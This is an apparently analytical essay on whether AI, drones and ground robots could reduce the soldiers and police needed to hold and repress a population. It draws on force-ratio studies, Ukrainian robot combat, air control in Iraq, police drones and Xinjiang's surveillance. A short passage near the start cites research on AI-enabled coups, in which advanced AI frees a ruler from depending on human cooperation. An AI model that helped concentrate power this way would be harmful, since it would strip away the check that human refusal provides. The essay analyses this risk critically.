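# Whether AI and robotics would lower the manpower needed to hold territory

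## What it takes to hold territory, and how the people are counted

Holding territory means keeping lasting control of a place and the people who live there. Where the inhabitants are hostile, armies and governments have needed large numbers of soldiers and police to patrol streets, staff checkpoints, guard buildings and find out who carried out attacks. Artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics could take over some of this work. Facial-recognition camera networks, armed drones and uncrewed ground vehicles are already in use, and software does a growing share of clerical work. It is much less clear how many people a holding force would still need.

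The number matters because it limits who can conquer or repress. A state that needs 200,000 soldiers and police to hold a neighbour has to recruit them, pay them and keep them there for years. A ruler who needs as many at home depends on their willingness to obey. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out that even dictators rely on soldiers for force, civil servants for government and a broad workforce for economic output, and argue that advanced AI could remove this dependence. They have in mind AI that outperforms top human experts and controls robots that can fully replace soldiers, which was far beyond anything available when they wrote. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) claims that existing AI systems have dramatically cut the cost and labour of mass surveillance. Surveillance is only part of controlling people, but if AI cut the cost and labour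 of the rest as much, states could conquer and repress with less money and the consent of fewer people.

Governments short of soldiers also have reasons unrelated to repression to want such machines. According to a 2026 commentary from RUSI, a British defence institute, Germany can barely find enough volunteers for its target of 260,000 soldiers, and Russia, already in demographic decline, has suffered roughly 1.4 million dead and wounded. Armies in that position will buy equipment that reduces the number of soldiers they need, and they could later use what they bought for the front in an occupied town.

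### Seizing, denying and holding

Military terms distinguish several tasks that people often call "taking territory." The Marine Corps Association's *Terminology and Graphics* quotes a definition of "seize" as clearing an area and obtaining control of it. The U.S. Army's *FM 1-02.1*, a glossary of military terms, defines "deny" as hindering or preventing the enemy's use of terrain, personnel, supplies or facilities, and "retain" as preventing enemy occupation or use of terrain. Seizing ends once the area is clear. Denying an area may require nobody there if weapons can reach it. Even retaining, in the Army's sense, concerns only the enemy and the terrain, so a unit could retain a hill for a year without meeting an inhabitant.

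Machines have made more visible progress at seizing territory and denying it to an enemy than at holding it. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) treats the capture as a milestone but warns against over-interpreting it. It also describes a front where the enemy can see and hit almost anything that moves within 20 kilometres. This is denial on a very large scale, but nobody can commute or keep a shop open there, so an army that denies a region to its enemy in this way does not gain a region it can govern.

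The number of people needed to hold territory also depends on what the holder wants to keep. Holding empty land mostly means keeping an enemy out, which takes little more than sensors, mines, weapons within range and someone to respond. On inhabited land, the holder also has to deal every day with residents who can hide fighters, pass on information, sabotage a railway or disobey orders. Keeping an economy working is harder still, because goods have to move and workers, including engineers and clerks, have to get to their jobs. A force can confine a town under curfew with comparatively few people, but the factories stop. Once the town reopens, the force has to check each lorry and commuter or let them through unchecked. Machines might therefore let very few people hold a depopulated border zone, but do much less for an occupier who wants a city's output.

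### Why the numbers follow the population

Soldiers once sized these forces by the number of enemy fighters, and a common rule of thumb called for ten or twelve government troops per guerrilla. Quinlivan (1995), an analyst at the American research institute RAND, rejected that approach in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*. The paper cited Richard Clutterbuck, a veteran of the British campaign in Malaya, who had called such ratios a "dangerous illusion".

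Quinlivan reasons that a force fighting insurgents has to protect the inhabitants from them and cut off any support the inhabitants might give them. It has to do both wherever people live. A village needs a guard whether the province has fifty guerrillas or five hundred, because the force does not know which village they will visit next. A province with twice as many villages therefore needs roughly twice as many guards, and the static part of the force ends up larger than the part that goes out to fight. Quinlivan limited the argument to conflicts in which the opposition has not yet progressed to mobile warfare with large units. Once it has, the size of the enemy plainly matters.

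The measure is therefore the force ratio, the number of security personnel (soldiers and police together) per 1,000 inhabitants. If *r* is the ratio and *P* the population, the force numbers *r* × *P* / 1,000. The examples here are Quinlivan's. The United States Constabulary, which policed the American zone of Germany after the Second World War, had 2.2 members per 1,000 Germans. Indian forces fighting Sikh militants in Punjab in the early 1990s had 5.7 per 1,000 inhabitants. Britain and its local forces maintained about 20 per 1,000 in Malaya in 1952 and in Northern Ireland for more than 25 years. In a country of ten million, those ratios correspond to forces of 22,000, 57,000 and about 200,000.

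The highest of these ratios is nine times the lowest, so population alone does not determine the size of the force. Quinlivan says it also depends on the level of protection or control the force must provide. The Constabulary could manage with few people because it faced a defeated country and had modest aims, such as keeping public order and suppressing the black market. Punjab is some evidence that a brutal occupier would need many people, even though it does not share the aim Quinlivan gave for stability operations, "to provide security for residents" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Force Size and Stability Operations*, 2006). Human rights organisations accused the Indian forces there of hundreds of disappearances and summary executions, and the campaign still took about 115,000 personnel.

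Analysts dispute how reliable the ratios are. Quinlivan called the cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and described adequate numbers as necessary for success but not sufficient. Others used the figures less cautiously. In the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency*, the historian Shawn Woodford traces how 20 per 1,000 became a rule. Quinlivan applied it to Iraq in 2003 and calculated that 25 million Iraqis would require 500,000 foreign troops. When the US Army's chief of staff told Congress that several hundred thousand would be needed, the deputy secretary of defense dismissed the estimate as "wildly off the mark". In 2006 a US Army and Marine Corps manual gave 20 per 1,000 as the figure often considered the minimum, but by 2014 the manuals no longer included force ratios.

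Later statistical work by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman found no threshold ratio that predicts success. *Force Sizing for Stability Operations* (Kneece, Adesnik and colleagues, 2010) did find a relationship between troop density and success across 41 campaigns, when density was measured against the population of the area where the force operated rather than the whole country. Its model puts the chance of success at 50% with 16 troops per 1,000 residents and at 75% with 40. The study counted a campaign as a success if the insurgents failed to win militarily, which includes stalemates. Even by that generous standard, raising the chance of success from 50% to 75% takes two and a half times as many troops, and no ratio ensures success.

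This dispute over how many people success requires does not change the reason the work grows with the population. A drone that finds and kills guerrillas more efficiently improves the smaller, mobile part of the force, but to reduce the total by much, machines would have to do the work that recurs in every street and village. Military planners have allowed for this possibility. A 2009 American manual, in a passage reproduced by Dupuy Institute historian Woodford, includes "supporting elements" in the ratio and says that these must account for technological sophistication, though the passage sets no rate at which equipment may replace people. Plans are still expressed as numbers of people. In February, Bernama (2026) reported that the international force intended for Gaza would eventually comprise 20,000 soldiers alongside 12,000 Palestinian police, or about 16 per 1,000 for a population of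 roughly two million.

### Five functions, and who counts

The work of holding a population falls into five functions:

- *Presence* means having armed people, or machines in their place, visibly on the spot and able to act there. A patrol that walks through a market and can break up a fight provides it.
- *Intelligence gathering* includes finding out who has been burying bombs beside a road.
- *Movement control* includes checking papers and searching cars in a checkpoint lane.
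- *Guarding* includes watching the fence of a power station and stopping anyone who cuts it.
- *Administration* is the ordinary business of government, such as issuing identity cards, collecting taxes and paying teachers.

One person often does several jobs at once. A constable on patrol also hears gossip, and a soldier at a checkpoint also remembers faces. This makes it harder to estimate how much manpower a machine would save, because even if a camera reads number plates better than the soldier does, the soldier may still be needed to search the car.

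The force ratio includes the soldiers and police who do most of the work in the first four functions, but it leaves out most administrators. Kneece and colleagues state that they sized only the military force, and that economic, judicial and public services, which their study did not cover, are also of primary importance. An occupier that brings in officials, or a regime that has to keep its own officials working, needs many people whom the ratio leaves out.

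Even within the security forces, the total depends on who is counted. The United States had about 2.3 sworn police officers per 1,000 inhabitants when Quinlivan wrote, or 3.1 police employees with civilian support staff included. The figure of 20 per 1,000 for Malaya omits a Home Guard of 210,000 part-time villagers. Adding all of them would raise it to about 58, although not all were armed or active at any given time. A government can thus appear to shrink its force by shifting work to people outside the count, and this can happen with robots too. Retraining a sentry as a robot technician is displacement, a move from one task to another that leaves the total unchanged. If the technician works for a private contractor, the force ratio falls even though the same number of people do the work.

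### The arithmetic of a single post

Much of this labour goes into posts, which are places such as gates, towers and checkpoint lanes that someone must staff for set hours. Keeping one seat at a post filled day and night takes 24 × 7 × 52 = 8,736 hours a year. A full-time worker, after leave, sickness and training, might supply 1,800, so a permanent seat needs about five people on the payroll (8,736 ÷ 1,800 = 4.85). The result changes little if each worker supplies 1,700 hours (5.1 people) or 1,900 (4.6). A checkpoint with two lanes and three people in each has six seats, and needs about 29 people if it never closes. A seat filled for only twelve hours on weekdays takes 3,120 hours a year, or fewer than two people.

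Soldiers on deployment work longer hours than this. Two of them can fill a seat for a whole tour by alternating twelve-hour shifts with no days off, but others must replace them when the tour ends. Quinlivan calculated that if a fraction *f* of the army is deployed at any time, the gap between a soldier's tours is the length of a tour multiplied by (1 − *f*) / *f*. With six-month tours, each soldier gets twelve months between tours if a third of the army is deployed, and twenty-four if a fifth is. When a third is deployed, the army needs three soldiers for each one in the field, so a seat filled by two deployed soldiers requires six in total. When a fifth is deployed, it requires ten. Quinlivan estimated that holding a city of one million at ten soldiers per 1,000 residents could occupy about a quarter of the regular infantry battalions in the US Army of 1995.

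A robot sentry that eliminates one post staffed around the clock frees about five people. Software that halves a guard's workload frees nobody if someone must still sit in the tower. A machine lowers the headcount only if it eliminates a post, shortens the hours the post must be staffed, or lets one person cover two posts.

### What a machine might reduce, and how it works

Claims that robots "replace soldiers" can refer to a reduction in any of four things: headcount (the number of people the whole task requires), casualties, cost, or the holder's dependence on people who could refuse an order. A machine can reduce one without reducing the others. Ukraine has used ground robots extensively to evacuate the wounded, carry supplies and lay or clear mines. RAND observes that these vehicles do not drastically reduce overall personnel requirements, because people operate them from a distance,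 but an operator survives the loss of the robot. A system that needs few people could still cost more than the guards it replaces if those guards were poorly paid.

Each saving also has a different effect on whether a state will attempt a conquest. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation that uses a game-theoretic model of two major powers confronting each other over a third country, concludes that autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving the prospects of success, lowering the economic cost and raising the political benefits of fighting, though none of these effects is guaranteed. It also finds that robotic technology made no significant difference to Russian public support for a military intervention in a proposed scenario, so fewer casualties should not be assumed to make a war popular. The model covers the decision to fight, and any years of occupation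 that followed would be a separate expense.

Which of the four savings a machine delivers depends heavily on how people control it. A person operating a machine remotely steers it and fires its weapon through a radio or cable link. Enemy jamming, bad weather or a hill can interrupt a radio link. A fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming, but it limits how far the robot can travel from its operator, and shrapnel or rough ground can cut it. An autonomous machine carries out a task without a person steering it, though a person may supervise several machines at once. Most ground robots in use are still remotely operated, and according to RAND their autonomous features tend to cover specific tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions the system has identified. Full self-driving across a battlefield takes a great deal of computing power. Putting the computer on board makes each robot more expensive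 and complex, while putting it elsewhere means the robot again depends on a link that can be disrupted.

The number of people saved depends on how many robots one person can supervise. Ten sentry posts staffed around the clock by one person each require about 49 people. If each sentry is replaced by a remotely operated robot that needs an operator's constant attention, the force still needs about 49 people to fill ten operator seats, although they are now out of rifle range. If each robot can instead watch its own sector and alert a human when something moves, and one person can supervise five robots, only two seats remain, and ten people can fill them. That saves 39 people, before counting the technicians who maintain the robots and the reserve that responds to their alarms.

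Autonomy also changes the fourth saving. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists how human operators constrain a weapon: a person can control only one drone, decides at human speed and may refuse an unethical order. Remote operation keeps that person behind every machine. If one person supervises five robots, fewer people can refuse, but each refusal would idle five machines instead of one.

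## Whether machines can replace soldiers' presence on the ground

Eight soldiers who walk through a market town twice a day do several jobs on each patrol. They watch the town, deter people from planting a bomb or burning a shop, and can arrive within minutes if somebody tries it anyway. They search houses and arrest people. They also protect residents who have cooperated with the government, such as a headmaster who reopened the school against the insurgents' orders, and they show everyone in the market who rules the town. A machine that does one of these jobs well reduces the number of patrols only if something else does the others.

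Most evidence on armed robots doing infantry work comes from the war in Ukraine. It covers watching and shooting fairly well, but little else that a patrol does.

### The robot that held a crossroads for 45 days

In summer 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade used a single armed ground robot to guard a key intersection at the front for 45 days. In Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault*, a spokesperson for the brigade's parent formation, the Third Army Corps, calls this the country's first fully robotic defence of a position. The robot was a Droid TW 12.7, a small tracked vehicle with a heavy machine gun, controlled by an operator about 10 kilometres away. Drones watched the approaches continuously. When they detected movement and the unit confirmed a threat, the operator received a signal and fired. Russian troops did not get through, and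 no Ukrainians died.

The robot left its position every two days so that its crew could service it about four kilometres behind the line of contact, according to Charter 97's *The AFU Combat Robot Held Its Own Position For 45 Days* (2026). Servicing took four hours at first and two once the unit had bought more batteries, so the robot was out of action for about 8% of the time and later 4%, not counting the drive. Its M2 Browning carries 300 rounds, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun*. Continuous fire would use them up in less than a minute. The corps's spokesperson conceded that there is never enough battery charge or ammunition.

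In Nasha Niva's *Secret weapon. Ukrainian robot machine gunner held off Russia for six weeks*, company commander Mykola Zinkevych estimates that the robot replaced three to six soldiers. Published accounts do not give the size of its crew, so nobody outside the unit can calculate the net saving. Keeping one operator and one drone pilot on duty day and night would take at least four deployed soldiers on twelve-hour shifts, not counting anyone needed to change batteries. If the drones would have been flying over that sector anyway, which is likely, the robot added only the operators, but the net saving was still well below six soldiers. The clearer gain for the brigade was that nobody had to sit at the crossroads under fire.

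The only sources for these claims are the unit and the manufacturer. The unit was raising money from the public for more robots, so it had a reason to advertise. Even if the claims are accurate, the robot's success depended on concealment. Nasha Niva reports that the Russians never hit the robot and did not suspect that the position had no soldiers in it. In a town, the inhabitants would see within the hour that a robot was guarding them.

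### Positions taken without infantry

Ukrainian units have also attacked with robots. Khartiia, a National Guard brigade, took a Russian position north of Kharkiv with 50 aerial drones and an undisclosed number of ground robots. According to 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots*, the brigade then sent in infantry to secure the position, and they found Russian corpses there. The brigade still needed infantry to occupy the position, although they did not have to fight for it.

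In January 2026, three Russian soldiers surrendered to a ground robot near Lyman. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, considers this probably the first recorded surrender to a remotely piloted ground vehicle. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said that uncrewed systems of all kinds had led more than 100 Russians to surrender that winter. These surrenders are some evidence that people will obey a machine they believe can kill them, which matters for any claim that machines could police a population. They are weak evidence that machines could control people who do not want to cooperate, because a soldier who surrenders has already decided to cooperate.

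In early November 2026 Ukraine launched a much larger attack, sending 28 armed robots against Russian lines near Lyman with no soldiers alongside, and Russian drones defeated them, according to Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*. Axe expects the loss to matter little because Ukraine is building such robots in very large numbers and a later wave could succeed. That reasoning suits an army that can treat robots as expendable, but a holding force needs the same patrol on the same street every day, so it cares more about how long each robot lasts. Near Kupiansk robots now survive three or four missions, where they once survived 12 to 15, a robot-unit commander told Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots “Persian elephants”*. The commander blamed mines and small explosive drones. A disarmed town would have fewer of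 both, so the figure is closer to a worst case than to a forecast for an occupation.

Fedorov, since dismissed as minister, launched the Army of Robots project in September 2026. *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (YAC News, 2026) lists two goals: using a humanoid robot in combat within six months and taking a Russian position without infantry within a year. The second goal is odd because Ukraine has already announced such captures. Perhaps Fedorov does not count a position as taken by robots if infantry had to walk in afterwards.

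### The forecast of 30 per cent fewer infantry

The largest predicted reduction comes from Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps. According to the Lowy Institute, he argued that units making full use of ground robots could need up to 30% fewer front-line infantry by the end of 2026, and eventually up to 80% fewer.

The corps has described this target in two different ways. In May an adviser to Biletskyi spoke of replacing roughly 30% of the corps's infantry with ground robots, according to Euromaidan Press' *From drones augmenting infantry to drones replacing it*. In June the deputy commander, Maksym Zhorin, said that Biletskyi had ordered a 30% cut in personnel at the forward edge by autumn, as reported in 24 Канал's *НРК до осені мають замінити 30% людей на фронті* (2026). Personnel at the forward edge include those who carry ammunition up and the wounded back, and robots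 were already taking over that work. The corps could therefore get much of the way to the June target while keeping every rifleman. Under either wording, a soldier who leaves a trench to operate a robot from a cellar 10 kilometres away counts towards the target, even though the corps still needs him.

It is unclear whether the forecast came true. By mid-November the corps claimed to have regained 277 square kilometres in an operation that relied heavily on drones and robots, and one of its battalion commanders estimated that robots handled about 80% of its front-line logistics. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026) reports both figures but not how many infantry were replaced. Ukrainian commanders still described robots as something that could help with the troop shortage.

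The tasks given to ground robots in Ukraine suggest that they have taken over few infantry jobs. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95% of robot tasks are supply or evacuation and only 2% are combat, according to *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026). National figures look similar. *Україна щодня застосовує понад 1000 роботів* (Ганжа, 2026) cites a German newspaper's report that Ukraine uses more than 1,000 ground robots a day, some of which attack on their own. It also cites the defence ministry's count of 31,398 supply and evacuation operations in October, or 1,013 a day, so these operations could account for nearly all of the daily robot use.

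Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that in some sectors of the front at most 12 fighters hold five to ten kilometres, with drones, robots, sensors, minefields and artillery doing much of the remaining work. That is between one and three people per kilometre. Livingstone also reports that front-line units often have only 50 to 60% of the soldiers they are supposed to have. They are short because the army ran out of soldiers, not because it automated their work, and machines have kept the line from collapsing. Still, a line held for months by so few people shows how far machines can stretch infantry when the task is to stop an enemy from crossing open ground.

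Analysts outside Ukraine doubt that robots can take over the rest of the infantry's work. RAND says infantry can climb, jump and wade through obstacles that stop wheeled or tracked machines, and for the foreseeable future it expects robots to support infantry more than replace them. In RUSI's *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, the land-warfare specialist Robert Tollast says ground drones would probably struggle to hold territory, and compares them to tanks without infantry. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* says that when small groups of Russians slip past the line and get into a town, soldiers have to go in and clear them out. Tollast also credits robots with regularly saving soldiers' lives, and none of these analysts says they are useless in a fight.

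### Crossing a field and policing a street

Stopping soldiers from crossing a field is a different task from policing a street. Anyone advancing on the robot's crossroads was very probably a Russian soldier, so the operator only had to detect movement, confirm it and shoot. The robot never had to find out who someone was, let a person pass, answer a question or take a prisoner.

In a town of 100,000 people with 200 insurgents, about one in every 500 people a patrol meets is an insurgent, and he looks like the rest. He can wait in a doorway until the patrol has passed and then bury a bomb, without ever crossing its field of fire. A tracked robot with a machine gun, however accurate, is of no use for most of the day. When something does happen, the right response is usually to talk, block the way, search someone or hold them by the arm.

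Even in Ukraine, the presence of civilians limits what armed robots may do. The defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska told Washington Technology that Ukrainians oppose letting ground robots decide to kill, because the army operates where children and elderly people still live. A ruthless occupier could drop that restraint and have machines shoot anyone who broke a curfew, treating people on the street much as it would treat people on a battlefield. Once the curfew lifted, however, 499 out of every 500 people the machines faced would again be harmless. An occupier that killed them at random would lose the labour it came for and give the survivors less reason to obey.

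The surrenders near Lyman suggest that a machine could give orders and people would obey out of fear. This might work on one or two people alone in the open. Faced with a crowd of 300, the operator of an armed robot can only fire or let them through. Less lethal weapons add some options. Israeli forces dropped tear gas from drones on crowds at the Gaza fence in 2018, so machines can help to disperse a crowd. It is much harder to use them to pick out and detain its organisers.

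### Holding a country from the air

States have tried before to replace ground troops with aircraft. Britain did so in Iraq, which it ruled under a League of Nations mandate after the First World War. A revolt in 1920 tied down roughly 100,000 British and Indian troops in a country of about three million people, or more than 30 soldiers for every 1,000 residents. The Royal Air Force offered to keep order more cheaply with aircraft, a policy that became known as air control, and took command in October 1922 with eight squadrons. When a tribe withheld taxes or raided its neighbours, an official delivered an ultimatum. If the tribe refused, aircraft bombed its villages and livestock until it gave way. Britain's annual military spending in Iraq fell from more than £20 million in 1921–22 to less than £4 million five years later.

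Aircraft account for only part of that saving. Troops had already put down the revolt, so a comparison with 1920 overstates how much aircraft saved. Britain had also since installed an Arab king, Faisal, whose government took over much of the daily administration. The air force also had many people on the ground. It commanded armoured-car companies, British and Indian infantry battalions, and the Iraq Levies, a locally recruited force made up largely of Assyrian Christians, while a new Iraqi army and police force grew alongside them. Intelligence officers living in the districts told the squadrons whom to threaten.

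Events in Kurdistan showed the limits of air power. The air force bombed the town of Sulaymaniyah several times to subdue the Kurdish leader Sheikh Mahmud, but the government regained the town only when ground troops entered it in 1924. Mahmud kept returning to revolt until 1931. The historian James Corum argues in *The Myth of Air Control* (2000) that the air force's later reputation for having policed Iraq by itself came in good part from its own publicity.

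British air control in Iraq could force a village to pay its taxes but could not protect the people living there. Bombs destroyed the houses of villagers who sided with the government along with everyone else's. Air control therefore suited a ruler who wanted little from the countryside and was willing to punish people collectively. Some of the manpower savings came from replacing British forces with Iraqis, which reduced London's costs more than it reduced the total number of people under arms.

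Turkey's war against the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group that began its insurgency in 1984, is a modern case with far better sensors. From 2016 Turkey flew armed Bayraktar TB2 drones over its south-eastern mountains. These drones can circle for about a day and strike what they see, so small groups of fighters on the move could no longer count on escaping before a jet or helicopter arrived. The fighting shifted across the border into northern Iraq. By the early 2020s Turkish ministers claimed that only a few hundred militants, or fewer, remained inside Turkey. The ministers had an interest in reporting a low number, but independent observers also saw the violence move out of the country.

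Turkey still kept gendarmes in the region, along with tens of thousands of village guards, who are mostly Kurdish villagers on the state payroll. In many Kurdish towns it replaced elected mayors with appointed trustees, backed by police. In northern Iraq the army set up dozens of outposts manned by soldiers. PKK fighters killed twelve of those soldiers in two days in December 2023, at a time of year when cloud and snow hamper drones.

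Drones played little part in the hardest urban fighting between Turkey and the PKK. In 2015 and 2016, young militants dug trenches and barricaded neighbourhoods in towns such as Cizre and Nusaybin, and soldiers and special police with tanks took months to retake them street by street. Armed drones had barely entered service by then, so these battles are weak evidence of whether drones could have replaced troops. The PKK announced its dissolution in May 2025 after its imprisoned leader, Abdullah Öcalan, called for it. Drones probably weakened the group's position, but politics also contributed to the outcome.

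Both cases fit Quinlivan's division of a holding force into a mobile part that hunts fighters and a larger static part that stays with the inhabitants. Aircraft reduced the mobile part's work, greatly in Turkey's case. The static part either stayed in place or gave way to forces of another nationality.

### Police drones and patrol robots

Police forces provide better evidence about streets, though it comes from places where most people accept the police. Chula Vista, a California city of about 275,000 people, has sent drones to emergency calls since 2018. A drone takes off from a roof when a call comes in, often arrives before any officer, and sends video to the officers on their way. By the department's own figures, the video made a patrol car unnecessary for a fifth to a quarter of the calls that drones attended. For instance, a caller may report a man with a gun, and the drone may show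 that he is holding a cigarette lighter.

The drones saved labour on two of the patrol's jobs, watching and responding, but staff had to fly them, and an officer still went to at least three-quarters of the calls they were sent to. The department chose which calls to send drones to, so the share handled without an officer would be lower across all police work. It might be lower still in a hostile town, where residents could make false calls or stop calling, and operators would not know where to send the drone.

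Deterrence is hard to measure, but researchers in Philadelphia tested it in 2009 by randomly assigning police foot patrols to 60 of 120 violent areas. After twelve weeks, violent crime was 23% lower in the patrolled areas than in the others. The benefit faded after the patrols ended, which suggests that presence has to be maintained to keep deterring crime. The public record on patrol robots contains no comparable trial and consists mostly of demonstrations and manufacturers' claims.

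In the best-known American test, New York's police put a Knightscope K5 into the Times Square subway station for night patrols in September 2023. The K5 is a wheeled robot of about 180 kilograms with cameras and no arms, and it could not use stairs. Officers accompanied it, so it did not replace them, and the department withdrew it after a few months. Police in China have shown off a spherical robot in Wenzhou and a humanoid in Shenzhen, both moving alongside human officers. A humanoid can wave, speak and direct traffic, but making an arrest requires it to grip a struggling person firmly enough to hold him without breaking his arm, and police have not shown a robot doing that as routine work.

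Price is unlikely to be the obstacle for long. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s former defense minister, dismissed suddenly, has announced Army of Robots* that Fedorov wants humanoid-like machines for $10,000 to $20,000 each and expects them to carry ammunition, evacuate the wounded, clear mines and hold positions. If such machines work at the front, armies will own large numbers of robots that can climb stairs and open doors, and the software could then improve quickly. But Fedorov's list covers only battlefield jobs, which don't require restraining people without hurting them.

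At present, protecting the headmaster who reopened the school requires a person close by. Even if he has a camera on his gate, an alarm in his pocket and a drone that arrives in two minutes, an attacker posing as a parent can reach him before the drone does. Once they are in the same room, the operator of an armed drone cannot shoot the attacker without endangering the headmaster, whereas a guard at the school door can step between them. A robot at the door might one day do the same, and even today an armed machine outside would stop a gang that came openly in a truck. The headmaster's neighbours will judge from what happens to him whether it is safe to cooperate.

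Machines may be most underrated as a way to show who rules. A drone that stays over a town all day reminds everyone below of the ruler without exposing soldiers to attack. The effect depends on whether soldiers respond when needed. Residents will fear the drone if they learn that it brings a squad to the door. But if they tip a patrol robot into a canal and nobody comes, they will conclude that the ruler is short of people.

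### A house search at night

Suppose an informant reports that a family of seven has a rifle hidden in its house. At two in the morning an officer takes twelve soldiers to find it. Four stand at the corners to stop anyone from leaving, two stay with the vehicles, and six go in.

Machines can already do a good deal of the work outside the house. One drone with a thermal camera can detect a man climbing out of a back window and follow him over the roofs, so the officer might need only two of the four soldiers at the corners. He would still need those two to catch the man and bring him back. An armed ground robot could watch over the vehicles, but it would need an operator somewhere else.

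A robot can enter a building before people do. In March 2024, police in Barnstable, Massachusetts, sent a four-legged robot into a house where a gunman had barricaded himself. It searched the upper floors, found him in the basement, and was struck by three bullets that might otherwise have hit an officer or a police dog. Officers then used tear gas and arrested him. The robot made the search much safer, but the police still came in force. Ukraine has more ground robots in combat than almost any other country, but it has not automated building searches either. EconoTimes, citing the Kyiv Independent, reported in November 2026 that two-person scout teams still do them.

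The remaining work is slow and physical. Soldiers have to wake the family, keep the grandmother and the children in one room, and watch the eldest son's hands. They have to lift the mattresses, empty the flour bin and pull up a loose floorboard. If they find the rifle, they have to decide whose it is and take that person away. The search still needs six soldiers inside, though they are less likely to be shot on the way through the door. With two fewer at the corners and perhaps one fewer at the vehicles, the party falls from twelve to nine. The drone pilot and robot operator bring it back to eleven, unless each can serve several searches in one night.

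An occupier could save all twelve soldiers by destroying the house from the air. But it would then have no rifle to trace and no prisoner to question, and the informant would know that the occupier had used his information to destroy the house.

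## Whether AI surveillance can replace informants, patrols and detectives

The soldiers looking for the rifle knew which house in the town to search because an informant had told them. Forces holding territory have traditionally relied on informants for this kind of knowledge, along with patrols who notice when a shopkeeper's son stops coming to the shop, and detectives who combine such details. Cameras, phone records and software now do part of that work, some of it far faster than people could.

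Suppose someone buries a bomb beside a road before dawn. To catch the bomber, the force holding the area has to collect a trace, such as a video or a phone signal, and identify whose it is. It then has to link the trace to the person's other movements and contacts, judge whether the person planted the bomb or was just passing by, and act, usually by going to their home. AI now does almost all of the work in some of these steps and very little in others.

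### From the camera to the front door

The best-documented attempt to police a hostile population with data is in Xinjiang, a region of north-western China where nearly half the inhabitants are Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. Zenz (2018), in *China's Repression and Internment of Uyghurs*, testimony to the US Congress, reports that the regional capital, Urumqi, had more than 160,000 security cameras by 2016 and 1,000 staff to monitor them day and night. If it takes five employees to keep one post staffed around the clock, about 200 were on duty at any moment, or one for every 800 cameras. Nobody can watch 800 camera feeds at once, so most of the footage was useful only if software searched it or someone reviewed it after an incident.

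Other data took far more labour to collect. Clarke (2021), in *Turning ghosts into humans*, lists iris scans at checkpoints, biometric data taken for passports and compulsory apps that searched phones for "subversive" material. The New York Times found that China used "an army of security personnel" to make minorities submit to this collection. New Lines Institute's *The Global Implications of Re-education Technologies in Northwest China* describes police contractors who searched people's phones with AI-assisted recovery tools.

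Software can identify people on a very large scale. Fair Observer's *Cultural Genocide*, an opinion piece, quotes a New York Times report that about 10,000 checkpoints in Urumqi made more than six million identifications in 24 hours, though the piece calls such statements outdated or grossly inflated. If the figure is right, and a guard needs ten seconds to compare a face with an identity card, checking everyone by eye would have taken about 3,400 full-time staff. The machines saved that work, but guards were still needed at the checkpoints to respond to alarms. In ChinaFile's *'Because There Were Cameras, I Didn't Ask Any Questions'* (2020), a student scans her card at a shopping mall, an alarm sounds and guards pull her aside. She usually said she had left her card at home and acted like a wealthy student from China's Han majority, but she forgot to do so that day.

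Software probably saves detectives the most time by linking records. *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide* (Zheng, 2026) describes a surveillance dashboard that a security researcher found unprotected online. The dashboard combined sources as different as face recognition at a ski resort and seats on trains into a single profile of each foreigner. A detective might wait days for those records if they had to be requested from each operator.

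After a roadside bombing, an AI surveillance system could produce within minutes a list of everyone whose phone or face appeared near the spot, along with their relatives and recent journeys. It could also rank them by how unusual their trip to the area was. But a baker on the list may have been out early because his oven broke, and usually the only way to find out is for someone to ask him and look at the oven.

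Some analysts expect machines to take over these last steps too. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, argues that AI surveillance can reduce the Communist Party's reliance on human police, although people will remain inventive and unpredictable. According to a summary from DGAP, a German foreign-policy institute, language models are already taking over the command-centre work of coordinating police units. The summary also predicts that robots will start arresting dissidents.

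### Ten thousand false leads

In a hypothetical city of 1,000,000 people, 1,000 are insurgents. A system that scores every resident from their records correctly flags 90% of the insurgents and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. That gives 900 true leads and, from the other 999,000 residents, 9,990 false ones, so only about one lead in twelve is right. This is known as the base-rate problem, and it arises because insurgents are so rare that even a small error rate among everyone else produces far more false leads than true ones.

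The system would still be very useful. Officers who visited residents at random would find one insurgent per thousand visits, and visiting people on the list would find about 80 times as many. If two officers spend a working day on each lead, the 10,890 leads take about 174,000 hours, or 97 people working full time for a year. A force of 20 per 1,000 residents would have 20,000 people in that city and could easily spare them. The workload grows if people's new journeys and phones keep triggering flags. If the system produced that many new leads every month, checking them would take about 1,160 people.

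The visiting officers also make mistakes. If they clear nine out of ten innocent people and detain nine out of ten insurgents, they will hold 810 insurgents and 999 innocent people. More than half the prisoners are then innocent, even after a computer screening and a check by two officers.

A ruthless force could skip the checks and detain everyone on the list, including 9,990 innocent people, but this would not save labour. With one guard on duty for every 50 detainees, and five guards employed for each post, holding 10,890 people would take about 1,090 guards, eleven times as many people as checking the list once. The detentions would also give thousands of families a reason to help the insurgents.

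These error rates are invented, and the real ones would probably be higher. Engineers can measure how often a face-matching program is wrong because they know who is in each test photograph. They have no such record of who will plant a bomb next month, and a detained man cannot prove that he never would have. The result also depends heavily on the rate of false flags. At 0.1%, the false leads fall to 999 and almost half the list is right, while at 5% they rise to 49,950.

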